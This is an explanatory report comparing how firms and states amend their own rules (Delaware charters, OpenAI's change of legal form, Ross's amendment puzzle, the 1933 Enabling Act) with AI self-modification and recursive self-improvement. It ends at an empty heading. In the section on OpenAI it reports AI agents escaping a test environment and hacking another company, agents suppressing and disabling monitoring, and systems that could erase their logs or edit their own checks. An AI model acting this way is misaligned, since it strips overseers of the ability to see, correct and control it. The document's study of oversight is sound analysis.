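# Institutional self-reorganization compared with AI self-modification and self-improvement

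## What it means for an institution or an AI system to change itself

Firms, states and some AI systems can change how they themselves work. A *self-reorganization* is a change that an institution decides to make to its own rules, structure or personnel. A *self-modification* occurs when an AI system changes its own code, memory or weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds), or helps to make the model that comes after it. Institutions have reorganized themselves for centuries, and courts, auditors and voters could usually follow what they were doing. AI systems that modify themselves are recent, and it is unclear to what extent people can supervise them in the same way.

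A company changes itself when its board amends the bylaws to require ninety days' notice, instead of sixty, from shareholders who want to nominate a director. Similarly, an AI coding agent changes itself when it edits its own instruction file to add a requirement that it run the tests before submitting a patch. Somebody has to check each change, and this report calls that person or body the *overseer*. The overseer is whoever has the standing to inspect a change and to refuse or reverse it, such as a board, court, regulator, auditor or engineer.

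The company's lawyer and the engineer can both compare the old text with the new. The lawyer can then predict fairly well what the amendment will do, because people will apply it, they will mostly read "ninety days" the same way, and a court can settle the occasional dispute. The engineer's text is just as plain, but its effect depends on how a model responds to it, and nobody can work that out from the text alone, so she has to run the agent. She can test the edited agent on a thousand tasks before the change takes effect, while a company has no way to try out a bylaw on a copy of its shareholders. The AI system is therefore not necessarily the harder of the two to check.

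### Charters, bylaws and constitutions

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law is a convenient example. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, founders create a company by filing a charter, formally a certificate of incorporation, with the state. The charter can be short. It gives the company's name, address, classes of stock and purpose, and the purpose can be one sentence permitting any lawful business. The bylaws are the working rules for how the company runs its affairs and what powers and rights its stockholders, directors, officers and employees have. They may contain almost anything on those subjects that does not conflict with the law or the charter.

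Once a company has taken money for its stock, the stockholders have the power to amend the bylaws. The charter may also give the directors this power, but the stockholders keep it. Most charters give it to the directors, according to H2O's *DGCL Sec. 109*, a note in an open legal casebook. The note adds that the two groups can adopt bylaws that contradict each other. Delaware's Court of Chancery can then rule on which is valid. This arrangement is a form of *change control*, a procedure under which someone records, assesses and approves a change before it takes effect.

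A constitution does for a state roughly what a charter does for a company. It sets up the offices, divides powers among them, and sets out how they make ordinary law and, usually, how they may amend the constitution itself. But a company's charter is subject to a legislature and courts that the company did not create, while the courts that enforce a constitution generally get their existence and powers from it.

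Institutions can change their rules, their structure and their people. For companies with publicly traded shares, US securities law makes all three kinds of change visible through Form 8-K, a notice that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* lists the events that trigger one: an amendment to the charter or bylaws, the purchase or sale of a large business unit, a costly plan to close plants, a change of control, the departure of a chief executive or the arrival of a director. Most of these notices are due within four business days. Changes at a private company are much harder to see. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *What are bylaws?* explains that the state has a company's charter on file but generally not its bylaws. The notice period in the example above could therefore change without any outsider knowing.

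### Scaffold, memory, weights and successor

The AI systems discussed here are built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers inside that function, which often run to many billions. The model predicts the next piece of a text, then a procedure measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This repeats over an enormous body of writing. Later stages reinforce answers that human raters or automatic tests score well. No engineer chooses any particular weight, and researchers can explain only some of what the finished numbers do.

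*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "agent" for a model running in a loop, in which it observes, acts and observes again until some condition stops it. The *scaffold*, which many engineers call the harness, is the ordinary program around the model that makes this loop possible. It includes standing instructions, tools, memory stores and rules for when to stop. People can edit all of it, and so can the agent if its permissions allow, which is why Chen and colleagues call changes to the scaffold the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

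An AI system can change four things, then, and they present an overseer with quite different problems.

- The scaffold is text and code. An engineer can read an edit line by line.
- Memory consists of notes and records that the system keeps from one task to the next. These are often readable too, but they pile up as the system works, and few people would review them one at a time.
- The weights change through further training. An engineer can save the numbers from before and after and subtract one set from the other, which gives a perfect account of what changed and almost no idea of what the change will do.
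- A *successor* is a later model that an earlier one helped to design, train or test. The earlier model's weights may stay exactly as they were, and there is a live dispute over what the "self" is when Anthropic's model Claude helps to build the next Claude.

How long a change lasts also matters, because only lasting changes resemble an institution's amendment of its bylaws. When an agent rereads and corrects a draft, the improvement doesn't carry over to later tasks. Chen and colleagues consider training during use longer-lasting, since its effects can last for a session, while edits to the scaffold can accumulate indefinitely. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish a reminder that an agent uses once from an instruction that it keeps.

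None of these four corresponds neatly to a company's rules, structure or people. The scaffold's instructions resemble rules. Retraining a model's weights is more like changing every employee's habits overnight, whereas a firm that wants its staff to behave differently has to persuade, train or replace them, and they can object or resign.

### Recursive self-improvement

*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is self-modification in which each round of improvement adds to the ability to make the next. The classic argument for it comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion"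 would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would not need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine.

Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Vernor Vinge includes this condition when he quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*, but Eliezer Yudkowsky's quotation in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* stops just before it. For oversight, the condition is the most important part of the sentence. Good wrote in his abstract that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles, which makes the difficulty of control plainer. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first one within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

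Good's argument is weakest where it moves from "a better machine" to "an explosion." Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 units of ability, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. If each round instead adds a tenth more than the one before, the total has no ceiling. Both series are recursive, and Good's premises do not settle which is more realistic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists computing power, energy, data, the pace of experiments and diminishing returns as possible limits on the gains. Yudkowsky, who takes the idea of an explosion very seriously, treats the size of the returns from reinvesting gains in ability as an open problem. The same question applies to firms, and evidence from Indian textile mills bears on it.

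Sienicki and Sienicki read Good as describing a feedback process in technological development that could run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automatic tests and data centers. This is looser than RSI as people often picture it, with one program rewriting its own code, but it fits Good's text, in which machines design *other* machines. A program can also rewrite itself without any recursion. The agent that told itself to run the tests has probably become a better programmer, but nothing yet suggests that it has become better at improving itself.

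Recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires more than AI researchers using AI tools. If a model writes the code for an experiment and saves a researcher a week, AI has assisted AI research. To call the process recursive, we would also have to show that the resulting systems are better at assisting research, and that this improvement continues from round to round. Even saving a lot of time at one stage may not shorten the whole cycle if the finished code then waits a month for scarce computing power.

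Pu and colleagues draw the line more tightly, and their example of a coding agent is the clearest available. They describe the agent with three letters. *h* is the way it does its tasks, *B* is the set of choices that govern how it learns, such as which examples go into its training, and *U* is the procedure that revises *B*. The agent has a bad habit of submitting untested patches, and it could deal with that at any of three depths:

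- It adds an instruction to run the tests first. This changes *h* and leaves the way it learns alone.
- It changes the rule that selects its training examples, so that more of them show a missed test and its correction. This changes *B*, and through *B* every later version of *h*.
- It changes the procedure that writes such selection rules. The old procedure counted failures and adjusted the rule directly, and the new one searches among several candidate rules. This changes *U*.

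For Pu and colleagues only the change to *U* makes the process recursive, and then only if the agent goes on to use the new procedure. With *F* for feedback on earlier attempts and *t* for the number of the round, they write:

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

*U* appears on both sides of the equation because the procedure takes the agent's record so far and outputs both new learning choices and its own replacement. This standard is useful for software but hard to apply to a firm, since nobody can write down a firm's way of improving itself as a separate function. The looser test inherited from Good is therefore the workable one for comparing the two.

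At all three depths, the goal and the standard for accepting a change both come from outside the agent. Chen and colleagues emphasize the role of this external standard. They use "bounded self-refinement" for improvement against a fixed external standard, and reserve "open-ended RSI" for systems that also revise the criteria or the machinery of improvement, without a fixed external standard. The coding agent that rewrites *U* falls somewhere between the two, because it has altered the machinery but cannot approve its own changes.

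### Legibility

*Legibility* is how far an overseer can tell what was changed and what the change will do. The word comes from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), where it has a broader and darker meaning. Scott, a political scientist, began by asking why states always seem to be at odds with people who move around. He came to see attempts to settle nomads as part of a larger project of arranging a whole society so that officials could tax it, conscript it and keep it from rebelling. Premodern rulers knew very little about their subjects, often not even who they were. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers made it possible for a stranger to find people and property. Scott compares this to the modern beehive. Harvesting honey from a straw hive often meant destroying the colony, while a modern hive has removable frames that the keeper can lift out and inspect.

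*The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) returns to the idea with the example of a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names work well for locals, but they can confuse an ambulance dispatcher because several nearby towns also have a Durham Road. State maps call it Route 77, which lets a dispatcher identify the road but doesn't tell locals where it goes.

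Scott was mostly worried about the damage that simplification does. Foresters in Prussia and Saxony planted single species in straight rows, which were easy to count and paid well for most of a century, but then the forests sickened. He thought large companies simplify in the same way. The narrower sense of legibility leaves out most of this and concerns the official's problem. He is an outsider responsible for something that other people understand better, and he has to judge it from whatever he can read.

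Two of Scott's observations still apply in the narrower case. The first is that measuring a thing can change it. When France taxed houses by their doors and windows, an inexpensive way to estimate their size, peasants built houses with fewer openings, and their health suffered for more than a century. The second is that an outsider who can't understand a place for himself depends on a local guide, who may mislead him. A board that knows its company only through the managers' slides is in this position, and so is an engineer who asks an agent to explain its own edit. Good's condition that the machine should tell people how to control it would put everyone in the same position.

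### Five questions to ask of a change

Particular cases, in firms, states and AI systems, can answer five questions about any change of this kind.

1. *What was changed?* A rule, a structure or a person; a scaffold, a memory, a set of weights or a successor. The answer largely decides how much an overseer can read.

2. *Who proposed the change, and who approved it?* A board with power over the bylaws can do both, and in an emergency such as an attack or an epidemic the Delaware Code lets it adopt rules that override even the charter, though stockholders can repeal them and they lapse when the emergency ends. For AI systems, Chen and colleagues distinguish a person who reviews each change, a person who audits the results of an automatic test, and nobody at all. Nearly all the papers they surveyed fall in the middle group. They concede, though, that the most advanced work goes on inside companies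 and is visible only as far as those companies publish it.

3. *What record reached the overseer?* A complete log that nobody reads is no use. According to Pu and colleagues, a reviewer needs to know what the system proposed, why the proposal passed and what actually went into the system.

4. *Did undoing the change restore the earlier behavior?* Stockholders can repeal a bylaw, but the director who won a seat under it may still be sitting. An engineer can put back an agent's old instructions in a second. If the agent has meanwhile trained on work that it did under the new ones, the old file will not bring back the old agent.

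5. *Could the change alter the overseer?* This is a matter of *write access*, the power to alter a thing, and of whether a system has that power over whoever checks it. Delaware law is alert to the danger. A company may not use its charter or bylaws to keep stockholders' internal claims against it out of the state's courts, or to make a stockholder who sues over such a claim pay the company's legal fees. It may dismiss its auditor, but if its shares trade publicly it must report the dismissal on an SEC form, along with certain disagreements between the two over the previous two fiscal years. An AI system that can edit its own tests, its logs or the procedure for rolling it back has write access of the same kind, and whether anyone hears about the edit depends on who else keeps a record.

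## Company law: OpenAI's change of form and directors' duty of oversight

A Delaware company's charter is harder to change than its bylaws, because an amendment normally needs approval from both the directors and the stockholders. Section 242 of the Delaware Code requires the board to first adopt a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. The stockholders then vote. In most cases the amendment needs a majority of all the shares entitled to vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If the amendment would weaken the rights of one class of shares, the holders of that class also vote separately and can block it.

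The company then files the amendment with Delaware's Secretary of State. The person who signs it affirms, under penalty of perjury, that the facts in it are true. The amendment takes effect on filing or on a later date within ninety days. The state keeps a copy permanently as a public record, so anyone can trace how a company's charter has changed since its founding.

A charter can also protect its own rules. If it requires a two-thirds vote of the stockholders to sell the company, a bare majority cannot delete that requirement and then sell, because Section 242 requires a two-thirds vote to delete it too. Some constitutions protect themselves in much the same way.

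Nonprofits have fewer checks. Most are "nonstock" corporations, which have no stockholders, and a majority of the governing body can amend the charter alone unless the charter also requires members' consent. Oversight by state attorneys general partly makes up for this. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity." According to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets or do business there, even if they incorporated elsewhere. Neither official has a seat on a nonprofit's board, but both can ask for documents, negotiate and go to court.

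### The board that removed Sam Altman

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research, and according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has controlled that subsidiary ever since. The nonprofit's directors thus oversaw a business that took billions of dollars from Microsoft and other investors. Those investors could not vote on the directors, who chose their own successors.

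On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and took him off the board. They said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They had the legal power to do this, and nobody else could legally stop them. Over the next few days, investors pressed for Altman's return, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the removal. By the following Wednesday, Altman was chief executive again. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board.

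The employees and investors had no formal power to change OpenAI's board, but they changed it in five days anyway. The directors agreed to leave because they would otherwise have been in charge of a company with almost no employees. Reversing their decision restored the chief executive but not the directors who had dismissed him.

WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors explained so little publicly that outsiders could hardly judge the decision. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which, if true, suggests that the directors themselves were poorly informed. Their power to refuse a change was about as strong as company law can make it, but it depended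 on employees' cooperation and on information that did not reliably reach the board.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI next planned to reorganize itself so that the nonprofit would no longer control the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began reviewing the plan on October 9, 2024, after news of it came out. Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser, and worked with the office of Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

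In early May OpenAI withdrew the plan. Under a new one, the nonprofit would stay in control and the business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must advance a stated mission and consider people other than its stockholders. OpenAI still disputed its critics' account, accusing the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta ten days later. But the Delaware Department of Justice says the two attorneys general prompted the new plan. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the board's chair likewise wrote that the company had made several changes because of its discussions with the attorneys general and was better as a result.

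The review of OpenAI's change of form was a fairly clear success for outside oversight. Two officials from outside the company learned of the change before it took effect, and the company dropped the most important part of it. The review took just over a year, which was possible because a company can wait that long to change its legal form.

The attorneys general let the revised plan go ahead, and OpenAI completed it on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion for that stake. Microsoft held roughly 27%, which Fortune (2025) valued at about $135 billion, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also got a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. By the end of the year, its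 equity was worth $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

The Foundation controls the company's board regardless of these percentages, because it holds a special class of shares, Class N, with the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% and still control the board. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its material assets, issue more Class N shares, give most other new shares a vote on directors, or amend its charter or bylaws to single out the Class N shares for worse treatment. On paper, therefore, the company cannot change its overseer's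 powers without the overseer's consent. The Foundation can give those powers up, though, because the memorandum lets its board decide whether to relinquish the Class N shares.

The agreements with the two states spread the oversight over several bodies:

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation board | Whatever the company's board sees, since nearly all its members sit on both | The changes listed above; it can also replace the company's directors |
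| Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation | Through its chair, all information that the company's directors regularly receive | The release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds |
| Delaware attorney general | Advance notice of significant changes in governance | Nothing directly; she can go to court |
| California attorney general | 21 days' notice of certain changes; quarterly meetings with senior people from the company, and twice-yearly ones with a Foundation committee | Nothing directly; he can go to court |

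California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material weakening of the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. That is short compared with the year the first review took. But the California Department of Justice can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and a notice that leaves out material facts does not count as filed, so OpenAI can't start the 21 days with an incomplete one. According to the memorandum, the attorney general relied "solely" on the information and representations that OpenAI had given him, much as Scott's official relied on his local guide.

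A second weakness is that the Foundation and the company have almost the same directors. When the deal closed, everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the company's, except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory," because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. The nonprofit board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 is arguably a counterexample, although his reinstatement days later rather supports Weissman. The deal addresses the overlap with a charter provision that lets the company's directors consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The rule is strict, but outsiders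 would have trouble telling whether directors had obeyed it, because it governs what they think about.

### The first year of the agreement

Both states required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on the US government's testing of AI models. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by campaigners against the restructuring, noted that he arrived about six weeks before the deadline. It also noted that two finance executives appointed in July sit on both boards, and that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors are now independent of the company's board. California's text requires a "current" director, which could mean someone already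 serving in October 2025, but even these critics count the condition as met.

The same critics complain that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before a serious incident in July 2026. A company can close a team without changing its charter, its mission or its Class N shares, and doing so doesn't trigger California's 21 days' notice. The attorney general might learn of the closure at a quarterly meeting or from the news.

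In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. California Attorney General Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026), and on November 16 he sued. He is asking a judge to make the company change its business practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told his office of more than 80 cases in which the company lost control of its agents during testing. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).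 OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem.

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are right, the attorney general's office could not find out how many incidents there had been, even though it had negotiated regular meetings and "timely information". The attorney general did better at following the change of legal form than the behavior of the company's AI systems, because lawyers had set out the change in documents meant for other lawyers, while tracking the systems' behavior required internal company records that a subpoena was apparently not enough to get.

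In 2026, a founder's lawsuit and the stock market also emerged as possible overseers of OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of the company's founders, had sued for $150 billion over its shift away from its original form, and a jury ruled against him in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In June, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a first sale of shares to the public, and it announced the filing because it expected a leak (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). If its shares come to trade publicly, OpenAI will have to report most changes to its rules and its board on Form 8-K.

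### The duty of oversight

Company law deals separately with changes that happen without a vote or a filing. Most changes inside a large company are of this kind, and directors learn of them only if someone tells them. Delaware's courts have therefore made it part of a director's job to ensure that someone reports them to the board.

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a health-care company that had to pay about $250 million after a federal investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients. Stockholders brought a derivative suit against the directors for letting this happen, meaning that they sued on the company's behalf and any damages would go to the company. In 1996 the Court of Chancery approved a modest settlement and said that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them.

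Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty and held that directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore what it reports. The directors won. Their bank had paid $50 million over its failure to report suspicious transactions, but it had a reasonable system for catching them, and the court did not treat the system's failure as bad faith by the directors.

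*Stone* also made oversight part of the duty of loyalty, which has a large effect on who pays damages. Under section 102 of the Delaware Code, a charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or acts in bad faith. A plaintiff therefore usually needs to show bad faith, rather than just carelessness, to recover damages from the directors personally.

For years these suits almost always failed. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave stockholders a better chance. It concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose listeria-contaminated products had killed three people. Board minutes obtained by the stockholder's lawyers showed no food safety committee and no regular discussion of food safety. Managers knew of positive listeria tests, but the company had no system for reporting them to the board. The Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical"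 for an ice cream company and let the suit go ahead.

Chancery has since let suits proceed against the directors of Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX, and of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, whose board allegedly disregarded years of warnings, including a subpoena from the Department of Justice. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the court held that senior officers owe a similar duty within their own areas. All these decisions came at an early stage, when the judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach. They are therefore a much better guide to what a board should have in place than to how often directors end up liable.

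### Whether the duty reaches self-improving AI

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post from March 2026, argues that boards already have this duty toward AI systems that improve themselves. It counts a system as RSI if it meets three conditions:

1. It makes lasting changes to the mechanisms that produce its intelligence.
2. Its ability to modify itself compounds from one round to the next.
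3. People have only limited control over whether each change goes ahead.

The first two conditions are close to the definition of RSI used so far in the comparison with firms, but the third describes the company's procedures rather than the machine. A system that met the first two but waited for an engineer to approve each change would not be RSI in this sense. This is a sensible line for a lawyer to draw, because a court could blame someone for the missing approval.

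Directors don't inspect software themselves; they rely on managers to do it and report back. The managers in turn rely on records that connect what a system does to a particular version, a decision and a person responsible. A system that keeps rewriting itself can overwrite those records unless someone has built logs that it cannot alter. Without the records, managers have nothing to audit or report to the board. If a company's main product depends on such a system, the system's safety and controllability are plausibly "mission critical," as food safety was at Blue Bell. A board that never asked whether the logs existed may then have failed to set up a reporting system at all.

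The post rejects the defense that these systems are too complex to follow. It points to design decisions that people made, such as switching off permanent logs to make a system faster, or letting a model deploy its own code without a second sign-off. It recommends human approval for sensitive actions, a sandbox that limits how far a change can reach, and logs that nobody can edit. It also gives examples of red flags that an officer should escalate, such as a report that self-modification has begun to erase logs, or safety measurements that drift outside their documented limits.

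In *Marchand*, the board's minutes were enough to show that it had no reporting system, and the plaintiff did not have to explain how listeria grows. A stockholder in an AI company would probably not need to prove what a change to the weights had done either. It might be enough to show that no one had told the directors whether a person approved such changes, and that the directors had never asked. Courts could therefore enforce the duty even if no one involved understood how the system works.

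The argument is weaker when it turns from missing controls to bad faith. Stanford Law School's post says that monitoring is expensive and that a company that skips it has usually made a rational choice to save money, which the post treats as a sign that the failure was deliberate. But courts generally leave decisions about cost to directors. The post also discusses the SolarWinds case, which weakens that inference. In 2020, attackers tampered with SolarWinds's software updates and used them to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Stockholders sued the directors for poor oversight of cybersecurity. Chancery dismissed the claims and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed, because the complaint did not plead specific facts showing bad faith. Delaware's courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risk unless they broke the law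 or ignored red flags in bad faith. So the more a board treated self-improving software as a way to cut costs, the more its case would resemble SolarWinds and the less likely its members would be to be held liable.

The post proposes that the company's lawyers present the matter to the board as one of safety and legal compliance. This is easier at the largest AI developers, which have reporting duties under California's SB 53. By the post's account, a claim would have the most support if someone told the directors that a particular design would make the system impossible to monitor, and they went ahead without adequate controls. This gives directors an incentive to avoid warnings, since a board that nobody warned is in a better legal position than one that ignored a warning. The duty to have a reporting system limits this advantage, but only when the board has almost completely failed to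 set one up.

One of the post's examples also shows how uncertain the first two conditions are in practice. The post suggests that a hypothetical logistics firm whose routing agent rewrites its own scheduling code every night might be a cleaner test case than a famous AI laboratory. In Pu and colleagues' terms, though, new scheduling code changes how the agent does its task, but doesn't by itself change how the agent learns, still less the procedure that revises its learning. A judge would need expert witnesses to decide whether the firm had RSI or just software that updates itself often.

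No court had applied the duty of oversight to recursive self-improvement when the post appeared. *Marchand* involved deaths and a heavily regulated product, and Delaware's judges have not automatically extended its reasoning to software risks. Even a successful suit would come after the harm and lead to a payment to the company, or perhaps to new procedures. Such suits are not a form of change control, because nobody needs a court's approval before a system modifies itself.

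OpenAI's own disclosures give some idea of what a real case might look like. Boone, citing California's complaint, reports that the company said in October 2026 it had found that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is close to the red flag about erased logs, although an agent that turns off a monitor has not necessarily modified itself. The fact that the company discovered and published this suggests that some reporting system was working. A stockholder who wanted to sue would need the minutes to find out when the directors learned of it and what they did next.

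## Constitutions that change their own rules: Germany, India and Hungary

Unlike a company's charter, a constitution usually has no outside legislature or court above it. Most constitutions contain an *amending clause*, which sets out who can change the text and how. Under Denmark's, Article 88, parliament has to pass an amendment twice, with an election in between, and then a majority of voters, amounting to at least 40% of the electorate, has to approve it in a referendum. Article 88 is itself part of the constitution, so it seems the Danes could use this procedure to make the procedure easier, or to abolish it.

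Legal philosophers have long debated whether a constitution's amending clause can lawfully be used to change itself. The question matters for oversight because the clause is often the last legal check on a government with a large majority. If the government can change the clause by following it, any government with enough votes can remove that check.

### Ross's puzzle

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969) that an amending clause cannot authorize its own replacement. The American philosopher Peter Suber, in *Self-Application*, simplifies the argument by calling the old clause AC.1 and the condition it imposes K.1. Suppose that K.1 is a two-thirds vote in parliament, and that parliament wants to raise the requirement to three-quarters. The steps are then:

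1. AC.1 is in force, so an amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds of parliament vote for it.
2. Two-thirds of parliament vote for a new clause, AC.2, under which an amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters vote for it.
3. Therefore AC.2 is in force, and an amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters vote for it.

An amendment that gets 70% of the vote is valid under line 1 and invalid under line 3. But the conclusion of a valid deduction can't contradict one of its premises unless the premises already contradict each other. Ross concluded that AC.2 cannot get its authority from AC.1. He also thought that a sentence cannot meaningfully refer to itself, and that a clause on amending "the constitution" therefore cannot cover itself.

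Ross knew that countries replace their amending clauses and that everyone treats the new ones as law. He explained this with an unwritten rule above the constitution: people must obey the authority that the amending clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. Nobody could change this rule, because no rule ranks above it and, on Ross's view, it cannot apply to itself.

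In *Self-Referring Laws* (1964), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had already answered an earlier version of the argument. He held that much self-reference is harmless, and that two procedures do not conflict if one applies before the change and the other after it. Suber's *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox* describes this as most people's first reaction. Ross answered that separating the clauses in time stops them from being in force together, but line 3 still contradicts the line it came from. Suber thinks adding "until amended" to the old clause doesn't help either, because permission to derive a contradiction doesn't remove it.

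Suber's own solution, in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (1990), is to accept the contradiction and deny that it matters. Ross treats legal change as deduction, in which every rule gets its validity from an earlier and higher one. Suber points out that no legal system could then have started, because the first constitution would have needed another before it. He builds instead on Hart's theory that the most basic rules of a legal system are law because officials and citizens accept them as law. People have accepted amended amending clauses in 47 of the 50 American states, with hardly any controversy. They can also stop accepting a limit, so Suber argues that a clause that declares itself unchangeable will fail if a later generation decides that its predecessors had no right to bind it.

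Suber explains countries' actual practice better than Ross does, but his account is less reassuring. In Ross's account, one rule can never be amended. Some researchers similarly hold that a limit on a self-modifying program must lie outside whatever the program can rewrite. If Suber is right, a constitutional limit holds only as long as judges, officials and voters are willing to keep treating it as a limit.

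### The Enabling Act of March 1933

Article 76 of Germany's 1919 constitution allowed amendments if two-thirds of the Reichstag's members attended and two-thirds of those present agreed. The upper house, the Reichsrat, also had to agree by a two-thirds majority. By custom, any statute passed with these majorities could depart from the constitution without changing its text.

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. In the election on March 5, his party and its nationalist allies won 340 of 647 seats, short of the 432 needed for two-thirds of the full Reichstag. President Hindenburg had already suspended freedom of speech and assembly and the protections against arbitrary arrest, in a decree issued the day after a fire in the Reichstag building. Police arrested Communist deputies or drove them into hiding, and none of the 81 could take their seats. Another 26 deputies, all Social Democrats,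 were in custody, in flight or ill. The rest met on March 23 in an opera house full of Nazi storm troopers. They first changed the rules of procedure to count anyone absent without an accepted excuse as present, so the opposition could not block the vote by staying away.

The Enabling Act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against. Those 444 votes would have been more than two-thirds of the house even if every Communist and Social Democrat had been there to vote no, so the arrests did not directly supply the majority. The majority depended on the Catholic Centre Party, whose seventy or so deputies voted yes, partly from fear and partly because Hitler had promised to respect the churches and the courts.

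Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 had five short articles. Its text allowed the cabinet to make laws without the Reichstag, and those laws could depart from the constitution as long as they left the two houses and the president's powers alone. Under its terms, the act would lapse after four years, or earlier if another government took over.

The exceptions did not last. In July 1933 the cabinet banned every party but the Nazis. The next Reichstag contained only members from the Nazi list, and in January 1934 it gave the cabinet power to make new constitutional law. Two weeks later the cabinet abolished the Reichsrat, and in August it merged the presidency with Hitler's chancellorship. The Reichstag renewed the Enabling Act in 1937.

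The Enabling Act took only a couple of minutes to read, and Otto Wels, the Social Democrats' leader, spoke against it in the chamber before the vote, so the change was easy to understand. But the Reichstag was responsible for overseeing the cabinet, and it had voted away its power to refuse whatever the cabinet did next. The Reichstag soon had only one party, which left it unable to reverse that vote.

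Article 79 of West Germany's 1949 constitution deals with two weaknesses in the earlier amendment rules. An amendment must expressly change the text, so legislators can no longer depart from the constitution without changing its wording. Nor may an amendment affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states. The Federal Constitutional Court decides whether an amendment affects these principles.

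### India's basic structure

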